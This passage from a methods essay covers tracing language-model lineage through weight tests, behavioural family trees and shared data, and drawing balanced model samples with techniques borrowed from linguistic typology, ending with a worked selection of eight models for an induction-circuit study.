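4. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

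Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. All 69 related pairs had p-values near zero. These included pairs with Llemma, even though it had trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. When they compared Llama 2 with four separately trained models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

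Someone could hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling its neurons. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test for the kind of MLP block that most current models use, which computes two values per neuron and multiplies them. Any shuffle that leaves the output unchanged should move both values together, so the test matches the two models' neurons once by each value and checks whether the two matchings agree. Its result is not an exact p-value, but it behaved like one on 141 pairs of independent models. The test also works on models of different widths. It identified the layers of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta had used to build Llama-3.2-3B, even though Meta had cut the width of the MLP blocks from 14,336 neurons to 8,192.

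These tests cannot distinguish a parent and child from two siblings. They also detect only one of the four routes. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture on the same dataset, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data, and the pair tested as independent. A student distilled from a teacher would also test as independent if it had its own random initial weights. A universality claim therefore requires a much stronger kind of independence than these tests measure.

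Merged models need a different method. In most merges, each weight is exactly or nearly a weighted average of the parents' weights. Bin Adil and Aamir sample the same positions in every model and solve for each parent's proportion, requiring the proportions to add up to one. For Monarch-7B they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, all within 0.011 of the published values. The method only works if the list of candidates includes the true parents. When they left another model's true parent off the list, the method divided that parent's share among the model's grandparents. Their wider search for relatives also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model has no relatives.

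Other weight comparisons are more open to dispute. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compares models by the spread of their attention weights in each layer. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, an analysis of this kind found a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, against roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. Chen and colleagues tested a similar score and found that models from the same series overlapped considerably with models of independent origin, so it is not obvious what a given value means, and Pangu's origin should be recorded as disputed.

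A developer with access to its own training data can use the exact tests in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) to check whether somebody else's model was trained independently of its own. Outsiders can run these tests only if the developer discloses at least part of the order in which its model was trained on the data.

### PhyloLM: a tree from short continuations

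When the weights are private, researchers can use only the models' behaviour to trace how they are related. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method from population genetics, treating each model as a population, each prompt as a gene, and each continuation as a variant of that gene.

1. **Choose the contexts.** They took 128 lines from a collection of mathematical web pages and cut each off somewhere between its 20th and 100th character. A second set came from computer code. A context such as "May the force be with" would be useless, because every model continues it in the same way.
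2. **Sample the continuations.** Each model continues each context 32 times, which makes 4,096 short queries per model. Only the first four characters count. Comparing first tokens would be unfair, because one model may write "Biden" as a single token and another as "Bi" and "den".
3. **Compute the distance.** Let P₁(a|g) be the share of model 1's continuations of context g that begin with the characters a. The similarity of two models is

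S = Σ P₁(a|g) × P₂(a|g) / √( Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)² )

where each sum runs over all contexts and continuations. The distance is D = −log S.

In an invented example with one context, "She drank a cup of", Model 1 continues with "tea" 24 times out of 32 and "coffee" 8 times. Model 2 continues with "tea" 16 times and "hot chocolate" 16 times. The numerator is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and the denominator is √(0.625 × 0.5) = 0.56, so S is 0.67 and D is 0.40. D would be 0 if both models produced the same continuations in the same proportions.

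4. **Build the tree.** Yax and colleagues use neighbour joining, a standard method in genetics. For n models, it computes

Q(i, j) = (n − 2) × D(i, j) − (sum of i's distances) − (sum of j's distances)

for every pair, joins the pair with the lowest Q, replaces it with a single branching point and repeats. Subtracting the sums prevents a model that is far from everything from being misplaced.

Suppose that models A and B come from one base and C and D from another, and that B and D have been heavily fine-tuned. The distances are 0.6 for A–B and C–D, 0.3 for A–C, 0.7 for A–D and B–C, and 1.1 for B–D. A and C are the closest pair, but A and B have a lower Q (−2.8, compared with −2.6 for A and C). Neighbour joining favours the lower Q, so it correctly pairs A with B. This works because the invented distances add up exactly along the branches of a tree, which real differences in behaviour may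 not do.

Yax and colleagues checked the method on the five youngest of nine Mistral-family models whose makers had published their ancestry. Two of the five were made from OpenChat 3.5, two from OpenHermes 2.5 and one from Zephyr-7B-β. They left out the four ancestors because neighbour joining puts every model at the tip of a branch, whereas an ancestor such as Mistral 7B belongs at a fork. With the mathematical contexts, the tree matched the true genealogy. With the code contexts, the branching was right but the root was in the wrong place. Five models can form only 15 unrooted trees, so a random guess would get the branching right one time in 15. The result is encouraging, but the test was small and the models all share one ancestor.

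The full study covered 111 open and 45 closed models, and most of the known families formed clusters. But OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models, from three different developers, were mixed together. Yax and colleagues point out that all three had been trained on versions of Common Crawl. With the code contexts, Falcon-7B was closer to the separately trained Falcon-40B than to Falcon-7B-Instruct, its fine-tuned copy. Prompt format also affected the results. Mistral 7B, queried directly, did not appear close to what the study lists as the same model behind Mistral's chat interface, which adds its own markers to the text.

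### LLM DNA: a tree from whole answers

Four characters leave out most of what a model does. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compare whole answers instead:

1. Each model answers 600 prompts, 100 from each of six benchmarks.
2. A separate embedding model turns every answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The 600 lists, placed end to end, form one very long list. Multiplying it by a random matrix shortens it to 128 numbers, which Wu and colleagues call the model's DNA. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result in geometry, guarantees that such a projection will probably preserve the distances between a limited number of models approximately.
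4. The distance between two models is the ordinary straight-line distance between their 128 numbers. Neighbour joining builds the tree, with the root at the midpoint of its longest path.

Wu and colleagues applied this to 305 models from 153 organisations. To check it, they used 83 pairs that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs, training a classifier on four-fifths of them and testing it on the rest. It was right 92 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for a classifier that used PhyloLM's distances. But most random pairs are easy to recognise as unrelated, and each test set had only about 33 pairs. When all the models used the same Qwen tokenizer, accuracy fell to between 83 and 87 per cent.

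The distances are a poor measure of how much training separates two models. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on 10 mathematics problems, its DNA moved by 0.69, compared with 0.80 for 10,000 problems. A small amount of training can evidently change a model's style of answering, and that change may account for most of the distance.

### Shared data and shared mistakes

When the training datasets are public, researchers can directly measure how much text two models have in common. Weight tests and family trees don't show this overlap. According to *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), the largest overlaps are between datasets built from Common Crawl. Two of these, C4 and CulturaX, share 9.16 billion tokens of Arabic, while ArabicWeb24 and CulturaX share 0.41 billion.

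The percentage of overlap between two datasets also depends on which one is being measured. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes the training of a Tamil language model, reports that 58 per cent of C4's Tamil text also appears in CulturaX, but only 7 per cent of CulturaX's Tamil text appears in C4. The percentages differ because CulturaX contains more Tamil text. A record of shared data should therefore give both.

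The evidence is indirect for closed models. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that models from three providers had memorised much the same passages of books, which suggests that their training sources overlap.

Shared mistakes are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests shared data, similar post-training and similar architectures as possible causes. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered "50 per cent" would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common, so part of the correlation comes from how error is defined.

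*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer. Two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, did so 97 per cent of the time. In a regression over many pairs, having the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size was associated with more agreement, as expected from the recipe route. But more accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure that discounts the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and still found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. Shared ancestry need not explain that trend, because capable models may be learning the same things.

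### Why a tree built from behaviour can be circular

Suppose eight developers train models with no weights, recipes or data in common, and five of the models arrive at the same mechanism for some large class of problems. This would be good evidence for universality. But those five models will probably also answer many prompts alike, so a tree built from the models' answers will tend to put them on one branch. If a researcher then corrects for ancestry with a regression on that tree, the five will count as little more than one case, which removes the convergence the researcher was trying to detect.

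*LLM DNA*, by Wu and colleagues, illustrates this risk. It defines one model as having "evolved" from another if the two behave similarly enough, whatever their history. Its list of undocumented relationships includes several plausible pairs of Qwen models, but it also pairs a small model derived from Qwen3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Falcon-7B-Instruct with a Qwen coding model. Synthetic data might connect these models, or they might just give similar answers, and the distance between their answers can't distinguish these explanations.

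PhyloLM's distances reflect more than ancestry. Yax and colleagues used them to predict benchmark scores for model families left out of the fitting, and explained about half of the variance. This is useful for estimating how good a model is, but worrying for anyone who wants to control only for descent, because two unrelated models could be close together merely for being equally good.

Choosing prompts unrelated to the circuit may not help much, because if models resemble each other in a general way, almost any prompts will reveal it. In Wu and colleagues' study, distances between models measured on two separate sets of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.78, and prompts made of random words identified related models about as well as real questions did.

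Related models can also behave differently. Zhu and colleagues compared models' next-token predictions and found that CodeLlama differed more from Llama 2, its parent, than two separately trained models did. A family tree based on behaviour could make such a model look independent, and counting it as a separate case would inflate the evidence for universality.

Linguists largely avoid this circularity. They usually establish families from regular correspondences in sound and vocabulary, and only then test whether word order correlates with the use of postpositions. For networks, provenance records and weights are the equivalent of sound and vocabulary, so researchers should use them first to establish lineages. Behavioural trees are still useful because weight tests cannot detect distillation, and researchers can examine closed models only through their behaviour. A sensible compromise is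 to run the main analysis on documented and weight-tested lineages, then repeat it with a behavioural tree. If a result disappears only in the second analysis, hidden contact and independent convergence both remain possible, and the researcher should report the result as unresolved.

### A provenance table

The table below lists eight open-weight models released between 2023 and 2025. A team sampling in December 2026 would need to add newer ones. "None" means a source describes the model as trained from scratch. A question mark means the answer can't be determined from the named studies, so the next place to look is the developer's documents.

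| Model and developer | Inherited weights | Close relatives by recipe or release | Training data | Distillation or synthetic data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, EleutherAI | None | Other Pythia sizes and seeds | Public; includes Common Crawl text | ? | Yax and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta | ? | Llama-3.1-70B | ? | ? | Release name only |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Meta | Pruned from Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B, pruned from the same model | ? | ? | Meta's statement; weight test by Zhu and colleagues |
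| Qwen2.5-7B, Alibaba | ? | Qwen2.5-3B | ? | ? | Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, DeepSeek | A Qwen model; version ? | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the same teacher | ? | Yes, from DeepSeek-R1 | Release name; behaviour in Wu and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, Mistral | None | Mistral-7B-v0.3; exact link ? | ? | ? | Yax and colleagues; Bin Adil and Aamir |
| Zephyr-7B-β, Hugging Face | Fine-tuned from Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Zephyr-7B-α | ? | Yes; teacher ? | Yax and colleagues; Bin Adil and Aamir |
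| gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI | ? | gpt-oss-120b | ? | ? | Release name only; the match with a Qwen3 derivative is behavioural |

Each entry should also give the date someone checked it, since developers revise their documentation and disputes are sometimes resolved. When the team later chooses models from the table, it must not treat a question mark as "none". As the table stands, the eight models belong to at most six known weight lineages, or five if the Qwen model behind DeepSeek's descends from Qwen2.5-7B, which a weight test could check. Readers can't tell from the table how many separate bodies of training text the models represent, because seven of the eight data entries are unknown.

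## Drawing a balanced sample of models

After recording which models are related, researchers have to decide which ones to examine. Miestamo (2025), in *Phenomenon-Based Language Sampling*, sets out three terms that linguists have used for this kind of decision since 1978. The universe is everything the claim covers, the frame is the part of the universe the researcher has access to, and the sample is what the researcher examines. For a claim about models, the universe is the population, and the frame is usually a list of models whose weights anyone can download.

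A balanced sample limits how many members come from any one related or interacting group. Not every question calls for balance.

### What each kind of sample can support

A large random sample of the world's languages would show what share have subject-verb-object order, as English does. It would not show whether languages *tend* towards this order, because about 40 per cent of the languages that have it belong to one family, Niger-Congo. *Statistical bias control in typology* (Guzmán Naranjo and Becker, 2022) quotes Dryer's 1989 criticism of a sample that included 33 languages from the Bantu branch of that family. The sample gave reliable frequencies, but the spread of Bantu speakers had raised some of them for reasons unrelated to grammar.

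A random sample of models from Hugging Face would estimate what share of uploaded models have an induction circuit. Someone building a monitoring tool that relies on the circuit might want that number. But it would depend heavily on which base models people like to fine-tune, so it would be a poor guide to whether training tends to produce the circuit.

To test a tendency, typologists use a probability sample, whose members are as independent as possible. (Statisticians use the term more broadly, for any sample whose members had known chances of selection.) Probability samples can't be very large, because a sample with more languages than there are families has to include relatives. Miestamo and Sinnemäki (2025), in *Sampling matters*, put the usual maximum at 100 languages. In interpretability, the equivalent sample has one model from each unrelated family.

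A variety sample is meant to include as many different types as possible, even rare ones. Relatives do less harm here, since a second example of a known type wastes effort but doesn't distort the list of types. Rare types are easy to miss. Guzmán Naranjo and Becker cite a finding that object-first languages have a median of 750 speakers, compared with about 5,000 for all languages. For models, a variety sample would include unusual designs, such as attention with a sigmoid instead of softmax, and networks trained on something other than English text. A single exception can refute an absolute universal, but the *proportion* of exceptions in the sample is a poor estimate of how common they are, because the researcher went looking for them.

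A convenience sample consists of whatever is easiest to get, such as the languages for which a linguist already has grammar books. GPT-2 small and the Pythia models are the equivalent in interpretability. Studying them can show that a circuit exists and suggest a hypothesis, but it can't support a claim about most language models.

Miestamo proposes the term "phenomenon-based sample" for a set of languages that the researcher picks because they show the trait under study. For example, to study relative clauses that come before the noun, Wu started with 117 languages that Dryer had found to have them, out of 704, and added 58 others. The equivalent for circuits would be to take models with known induction heads and examine which components supply input to those heads. This works well for testing an implicational claim, such as the one that links induction heads to previous-token heads. It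 can't show how common induction heads are, since every model in the sample has them. It may also miss models whose induction heads nobody has noticed, and those could be the unusual ones.

### Counting groups instead of cases

Dryer counts genera instead of languages to account for relatedness. A genus is a group of languages about as closely related as the Slavic languages or another subfamily of Indo-European. In the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), a language with no known relatives counts as its own genus and its own family. Dryer then sorts the genera into six continent-sized areas, because neighbouring genera may have borrowed from each other.

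The claim that languages with the object before the verb tend to put adjectives before nouns shows how much this matters. These are Dryer's counts of genera that contain such languages:

| Adjective order | Africa | Eurasia | Southeast Asia and Oceania | Australia and New Guinea | North America | South America | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the noun | 7 | 28 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 62 |
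| After the noun | 25 | 6 | 9 | 22 | 15 | 19 | 96 |

A linguist who knew only the languages of Eurasia would see 28 genera that put the adjective before the noun and 6 that put it after, and would feel safe claiming a universal. In each of the other five areas, the opposite order is more than twice as common. (The area figures for adjectives before the noun add up to 57, not the 62 that Dryer gives, but the difference doesn't affect any of the comparisons.) A genus can appear in both rows, as Semitic does because Amharic puts the adjective first and Akkadian put it last.

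The areas also allow a rough significance test. Among verb-final languages, Dryer found more genera with postpositions than with prepositions in all six areas. If the areas are independent and each is equally likely to lean either way, the chance that all six lean the same way is 2 × (1/2)^6, or 1 in 32. For adjective order, the corresponding chance that five or more of the six areas agree is about 22 per cent. Dryer's table removes the evidence for a tendency to put adjectives first, but by this test it's only weak evidence for the opposite tendency.

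For models, the natural equivalent of a genus is the model family, and the equivalent of an area is a group of families that share training data or a teacher model. This mapping is a proposal, not established practice. The areas are its weak part because few developers disclose what their training data contained.

### Quotas by genus and area

Dryer could count every language in a database because other people had already written the grammars. Researchers who have to do the dissecting themselves need to choose a few cases in advance. The Genus-Macroarea method uses genera and areas to do this, and *A language sample for a typological study of caritives* describes a draw on much the same plan. (Caritives are grammatical forms that express "without".) The steps were these:

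1. The team listed every genus it could find, 660 in all. It left out sign languages, extinct languages, and creoles and pidgins, which grew out of contact between languages.
2. It gave each of the six areas a number of places in proportion to its genera. With 150 places, an area with 132 of the 660 genera would get 150 × 132/660 = 30.
3. Within each area it took no more than one language per genus and gave larger families more places. It also considered which languages had good modern grammars, dictionaries with example sentences, and collections of analysed texts.

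The last step allows some selection by convenience, but the quotas have already limited the harm this can do. A team sampling models might likewise prefer, within a family, the model with saved checkpoints. Merged models are the counterpart of creoles. If a merged model's parents come from different families, the team must either leave it out or count it as a relative of all of them.

### The diversity value

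Quotas by genus treat a genus of two languages and one of fifty alike. Rijkhoff and colleagues proposed another approach in 1993, which uses the whole shape of a family tree. Brigada Villa (2025), in *MakeItSample*, describes software that carries out the calculation. It goes through the tree level by level and gives each level a score:

C_i = C_(i−1) + (N_i − N_(i−1)) × (L − i + 1)/L

N_i is the number of branches at level i, N_0 is 1 for the root, L is the number of levels below the root in the deepest tree, and C_0 is zero. The diversity value is the average of the scores over the tree's own levels. Because the last factor shrinks as i grows, early splits count more than late ones.

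For example, a sampling frame might arrange each family of models in a two-level tree, with weight lineages at level 1 and individual models at level 2. One family has six models that all share Mistral 7B's weights. Another has three Qwen2.5 models in two lineages.

| Family | Lineages | Models | C_1 | C_2 | Diversity value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 + 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 | 1.25 |
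| Qwen2.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 + 1 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 1.25 |

The two families count equally, although one has twice as many models, because a separate training run counts for more than another fine-tuned copy. This weighting seems about right for a study of what training produces.

If the sample has more places than there are families, Brigada Villa's program gives each family one place and assigns the rest by random draw, weighted by the diversity values. It then divides each family's places among its branches in the same way. If there are fewer places than families, the same weighted draw selects which families to include.

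Under this formula, publishing a fine-tuned copy of a model with no relatives would lower that model's chances of selection. By convention, a language with no relatives gets a value of 1 so that it has some chance of selection. A lone model would get the same value, but a family with one base model and one fine-tuned copy gets only 0.25 when its tree has the same two levels. A team could fix this by setting a minimum value of 1 for every family.

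A bigger worry is that the result depends on which family tree the researcher uses. In 2016, typologists comparing the diversity value with the Genus-Macroarea method calculated quotas for 200 languages under two standard classifications. The Austronesian family got 31 places under Ethnologue's classification but only one under Glottolog's. Glottolog recognises so many small families that each got roughly one place, and the quota for Australia and New Guinea rose from 33 to 77. A team sampling models must similarly decide whether Llama 2 and Llama 3 are one family or two. It should decide before seeing any circuits and repeat the draw with the other answer.

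### Choosing by distance

All these methods assume that members of the same family are more alike than members of different families. In *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (2026), Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues tested this assumption with Grambank, a database that covers 195 grammatical features in 2,467 languages. For 32 per cent of the languages, the most similar language belonged to a different family. In most of the 25 largest families, two languages shared on average less than 60 per cent of their feature values. A sample with one language per family may therefore contain several with nearly the same structure.

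Their alternative is to measure structure directly. The distance between two languages is

distance = √( (d/k) × sum of squared differences )

where d is the number of features, k is the number that are known for both languages, and the sum runs over those k. The factor d/k makes up for gaps in the data. If a frame records five yes-or-no features, and two models differ on two of the four that are known for both, the distance is √(5/4 × 2) = 1.58. This assumes that unknown features differ about as often as known ones, which is risky when much is unknown. Ploeger and colleagues dropped languages with more than a quarter of their features missing.

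They offer two ways to pick a sample from these distances. Both start with the language that has the greatest total distance from all the others. MaxSum then repeatedly adds the language with the greatest total distance from those already chosen. This finds extremes, as a variety sample should, but it may pick two outliers that are close to each other. MaxMin instead adds the language whose *nearest* neighbour in the sample is furthest away. This keeps the sampled languages apart, so MaxMin suits a probability sample better.

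Ploeger and colleagues then checked how well samples of 20 languages predicted a language model's accuracy across about 1,500 languages. The task was to sort Bible verses by topic, and the results below are for XLM-R Large, an older multilingual model. The distances come from separate samples drawn from all of Grambank.

| Method | Average distance within the sample | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | 0.72 | 59.7% |
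| Random | 0.75 | 12.4% |
| Random, spread over genera | 0.76 | 10.3% |
| MaxMin | 0.84 | 13.6% |
| MaxSum | 0.86 | 5.9% |
| All languages | – | 10.1% |

The convenience sample of the languages used most in earlier papers overstated accuracy nearly sixfold. This is presumably partly because popular languages also make up much of the training data, but the same pattern held when the team sampled only from languages the models had seen in training.

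Spreading a sample over genera hardly increased its structural diversity, yet it came closest to the true average, which complicates the case against using genera. That result is an average over ten draws, which varied by about 3 points, so a single draw could easily have done worse than MaxMin. Still, maximizing diversity is a different goal from estimating the average, and MaxSum's low score shows that a collection of extremes can misrepresent the typical case.

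Choosing a sample by structure can be circular, as can using a family tree built from behaviour. Ploeger and colleagues note that typologists usually avoid sampling by structure because structure is also what they want to explain. Ploeger and colleagues can use it because they study the performance of language models, not grammar. Interpretability researchers can measure the distance between models by architecture or training data, but not by anything close to the circuit they are studying.

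### What the frame leaves out

A sampling method can select only models that are on the list it draws from. Similarly, linguists can sample only languages that somebody has described, and Guzmán Naranjo and Becker cite an estimate that grammars of more than 300 pages exist for only about 23 per cent of languages.

Missing grammars are only part of the problem. *Sampling and genealogical coverage in WALS* (Hammarström, 2009) compared the atlas with a database of the families that had good enough descriptions for the editors to use. The core sample of 200 languages had too many from Eurasia and too few from South America and New Guinea. The sample of 1,370 languages for verb-object order had too many from North America and again too few from South America and New Guinea. The editors could therefore have drawn better samples from the existing grammars. Hammarström concludes that simple statistics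 from these samples don't support sound inferences about how features are distributed.

Interpretability has both problems. Closed models, which include the most capable ones, are missing from the sampling frame, and researchers sample unevenly from the models that are available. In the studies by Trott, by Bayat Makou and colleagues and by Nainani and colleagues, the largest model has 1.4 billion parameters, and all the models are transformers trained mostly on English. Three studies are too few to represent the field, and small models are a sensible choice when the analysis is slow. But anyone who pools published circuits to argue for universality inherits this skew, much as users of WALS inherit its excess of Eurasian languages.

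Balancing a sample can correct for uneven use of the models in the sampling frame, but it can't make up for models missing from the frame. The simplest remedy is to narrow the claim, for example to "open transformer language models with 1 to 21 billion parameters". A developer of a closed model could also apply a published coding sheet to its own weights and report the codes without releasing anything else. Until someone does that, a claim that extends to closed models rests on the assumption that they resemble open ones in the relevant respect.

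### Balance now or correct later

Some typologists doubt that strict sampling is worth the effort. Guzmán Naranjo and Becker repeat two objections by Michael Cysouw: sampling discards already scarce data, and even a careful sample may contain related languages whose relationship nobody has recognised. They propose keeping all the available languages and using a statistical model to account for ancestry and contact. They still require the sample to be varied enough to cover the different families and areas.

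Miestamo and Sinnemäki read a later article by the same pair as going further and accepting convenience samples. They agree that a statistical model handles bias better than sampling does, but point out that it can't supply variation the sample lacks. In their example, a sample of 200 languages contains 190 Austronesian languages and 10 from the Tupian family of South America, and no correction could make it good evidence about the world's languages. They advise sampling for variety and then correcting for bias statistically, which seems right for neural networks too.

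The complaint about wasted data is weaker for circuits, because in most cases the data don't exist yet. Thirty-six extraction runs on each of 25 models make 900 runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about ten GPU hours per run for small models. At that rate, 25 models would take 9,000 hours and eight would take 2,880. Since the team can't run everything, it may as well use its hours on models that differ. If somebody has already coded all 25, there is no reason to discard 17 of them.

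### From 25 models to eight

Suppose a team wants to test the claim that pretraining tends to produce the induction circuit in open transformer language models with 1 to 21 billion parameters, released from 2022 to 2025. The team can test eight models. To keep the example small, its sampling frame has 25 models, though a real one would have far more. In the table, semicolons separate weight lineages, and each lineage begins with its oldest member.

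| Family | Models in the frame |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B-v1.5, CodeLlama-7B, Llemma-7B; Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
| Mistral (Mistral) | Mistral-7B-v0.1, Zephyr-7B-β, OpenChat 3.5, OpenHermes 2.5, Monarch-7B, SOLAR-10.7B |
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | Qwen2.5-3B; Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | Pythia-1B; Pythia-1.4B |
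| Gemma (Google) | Gemma-7B; Gemma-2-2B |
| Falcon (Technology Innovation Institute) | Falcon-7B, Falcon-7B-Instruct |
| OPT (Meta) | OPT-6.7B |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | gpt-oss-20b |

When the team is unsure whether two models share ancestry, it assumes they do. It therefore groups DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model with Qwen2.5-7B, even though a weight test might separate them. If the assumption is wrong, the team loses one candidate, whereas treating related models as independent could count one case twice.

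The sampling frame is unbalanced because Llama and Mistral are only two of its eight families but account for 14 of its 25 models. If a variant of the circuit occurred in every model from those two families and nowhere else, it would still be in 56 per cent of the models.

The claim is about what pretraining produces, so the team removes the descendants and keeps only the oldest model in each lineage. This removes 13 models and leaves 12. If the claim were about whether fine-tuning preserves the circuit, the team would have kept the descendants and compared each with its parent.

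There are eight families and eight places in the sample, so each family gets one place. Mistral-7B-v0.1, Falcon-7B, OPT-6.7B and gpt-oss-20b are included because each is now the only candidate from its family. The other four families have two candidates each.

**Use architecture to choose between the rest.** The team records five yes-or-no features from each model's published configuration. They are features that might plausibly affect how an induction circuit forms:

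- whether the model marks position by rotating queries and keys ("rotary" encoding) instead of adding a learned vector for each position
- whether attention and MLP blocks work side by side instead of in turn
- whether several heads share the same keys
- whether some layers can attend only to nearby tokens
- whether each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks, known as experts

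| Features present | Candidates |
|---|---|
| None | OPT-6.7B |
| Rotary | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B |
| Rotary, shared keys | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Rotary, shared keys, nearby tokens | Mistral-7B-v0.1, Gemma-2-2B |
| Rotary, shared keys, nearby tokens, experts | gpt-oss-20b |
| Rotary, side by side | Pythia-1B, Pythia-1.4B |
| Rotary, side by side, shared keys | Falcon-7B |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B match on all five features even though they come from different companies, while Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B, both from Meta, differ on one. Ploeger and colleagues found the same problem in languages, where family does not reliably predict structure.

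With so few features, MaxMin alone can choose only the first few models. It starts with gpt-oss-20b. OPT-6.7B and the two Pythia models tie for second, and if OPT-6.7B is drawn, Falcon-7B follows. Every remaining candidate then differs by at most one feature from a model already in the sample, so the method can't rank them. The team therefore uses the features only to make sure that all seven designs appear. The four automatic choices, any one Qwen model and any one Pythia model cover six of them. Either Llama-2-7B or Gemma-7B completes the set.

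| Chosen model | Reason | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Only candidate from its family, and the only one with experts | None |
| OPT-6.7B | Only candidate from its family, and the only one with learned positions | None |
| Falcon-7B | Only candidate from its family, and a design of its own | None |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Its other five family members inherited its weights | None |
| Gemma-7B | Completes the set of designs; Google trained Gemma-2-2B to imitate a larger model, so its circuits might reflect its teacher | Gemma-2-2B |
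| Llama-3.1-8B | Won a coin toss against Llama-2-7B, since all seven designs appear either way | Llama-2-7B |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same recorded design as Qwen2.5-7B, but adds a smaller model to a sample in which most have about 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Pythia-1.4B | Won a coin toss against Pythia-1B | Pythia-1B |

The team breaks ties between models by tossing a coin because, if it chose freely, it might favour models it already knew. Those are likely to be the ones in which somebody has already found the circuit.

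The team should report the sample's weaknesses along with its results. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b only after training it further following pretraining. If the circuit were missing there, the team couldn't tell whether pretraining had failed to produce it or later training had removed it. OPT, Pythia and Falcon all learned from versions of Common Crawl, so a cautious reader might count them as one group, leaving six groups instead of eight. The other five may also share data, but their developers haven't published enough to check.

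Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B are also the only two models that run their attention and MLP blocks in parallel. If both had an unusual form of the circuit, the cause might be the parallel design or the data they share. Guzmán Naranjo and Becker recount a similar problem in a study by Johanna Nichols, which seemed to link verb-initial order with head marking (for example, putting grammatical markers on the verb instead of on its nouns). Dryer objected that most of the verb-initial languages in the study came from North America, where head marking is common anyway. To separate design from data, the team would need to find a parallel model trained on other text, or train one.

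The team should publish a dated list of the models and reserves before it runs anything. It can replace a model with a reserve if the software can't load the model or a licence forbids the work. It shouldn't replace a model for failing to continue repeated text, since that failure is a result, and quite possibly the exception the team was looking for.

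## Varying seeds, size and training regime

Researchers can't tell from released models alone whether an unusual circuit in Pythia and Falcon comes from their parallel design or from the web text they share, however carefully they balance the sample. Linguists usually can't run an experiment to separate such causes, but interpretability researchers can train a network twice, change one thing the second time, and compare the circuits.

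### What each contrast can show

| What changes | What stays fixed | What a difference in the circuit would show |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Architecture, data, objective, length of training | Chance affects whether or how the circuit forms |
| Size | Data, objective, general design | The circuit depends on depth, width or capacity |
| Data | Architecture, objective, length of training | The circuit depends on something in the text |
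| Architecture | Data and its order, objective | The circuit depends on the design |
| Objective | Architecture, data | The circuit depends on what training rewards |
| Base or post-trained | The pretrained weights | Later training altered the circuit, whatever first produced it |

Comparisons across seeds, sizes and training regimes often change more than one thing at once. A larger model usually has more layers, wider vectors and more heads, so a difference between sizes could come from any of these. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 extra Pythia models whose seeds set both the initial weights and how documents were shuffled and packed into training sequences, so a difference between two runs could come from either. They also note that Pythia's phases of learning come at about the same point in training as those of encoder-only models such as BERT. Encoder-only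 models learn to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, and they attend to the text on both sides of a word, so this comparison changes both the objective and the architecture.

If all ten seeds of Pythia-160M have an induction circuit, that shows only that this training recipe reliably produces one. Even with another hundred seeds, we would learn little about models of other sizes or models trained differently. But one seed without the circuit is enough to refute the claim that *every* transformer trained on English text develops it.

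### Previous-token heads across seeds

Trott's study of previous-token heads, which found that they form at a consistent time but not in a consistent layer, is a seed contrast repeated at four sizes. It covers 36 models, each at 16 checkpoints. Trott ran every model on sentences from ten English stories and scored each head h by

R_h = [A_h(2, 1) + A_h(3, 2) + … + A_h(n, n−1)] / (n − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in the sentence and A_h(i, j) is the share of attention that token i gives to token j. If a head gives the previous token 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 of its attention in a four-token sentence, its score is 0.8. For the timing analysis, Trott followed the highest-scoring head in each model over the course of training.

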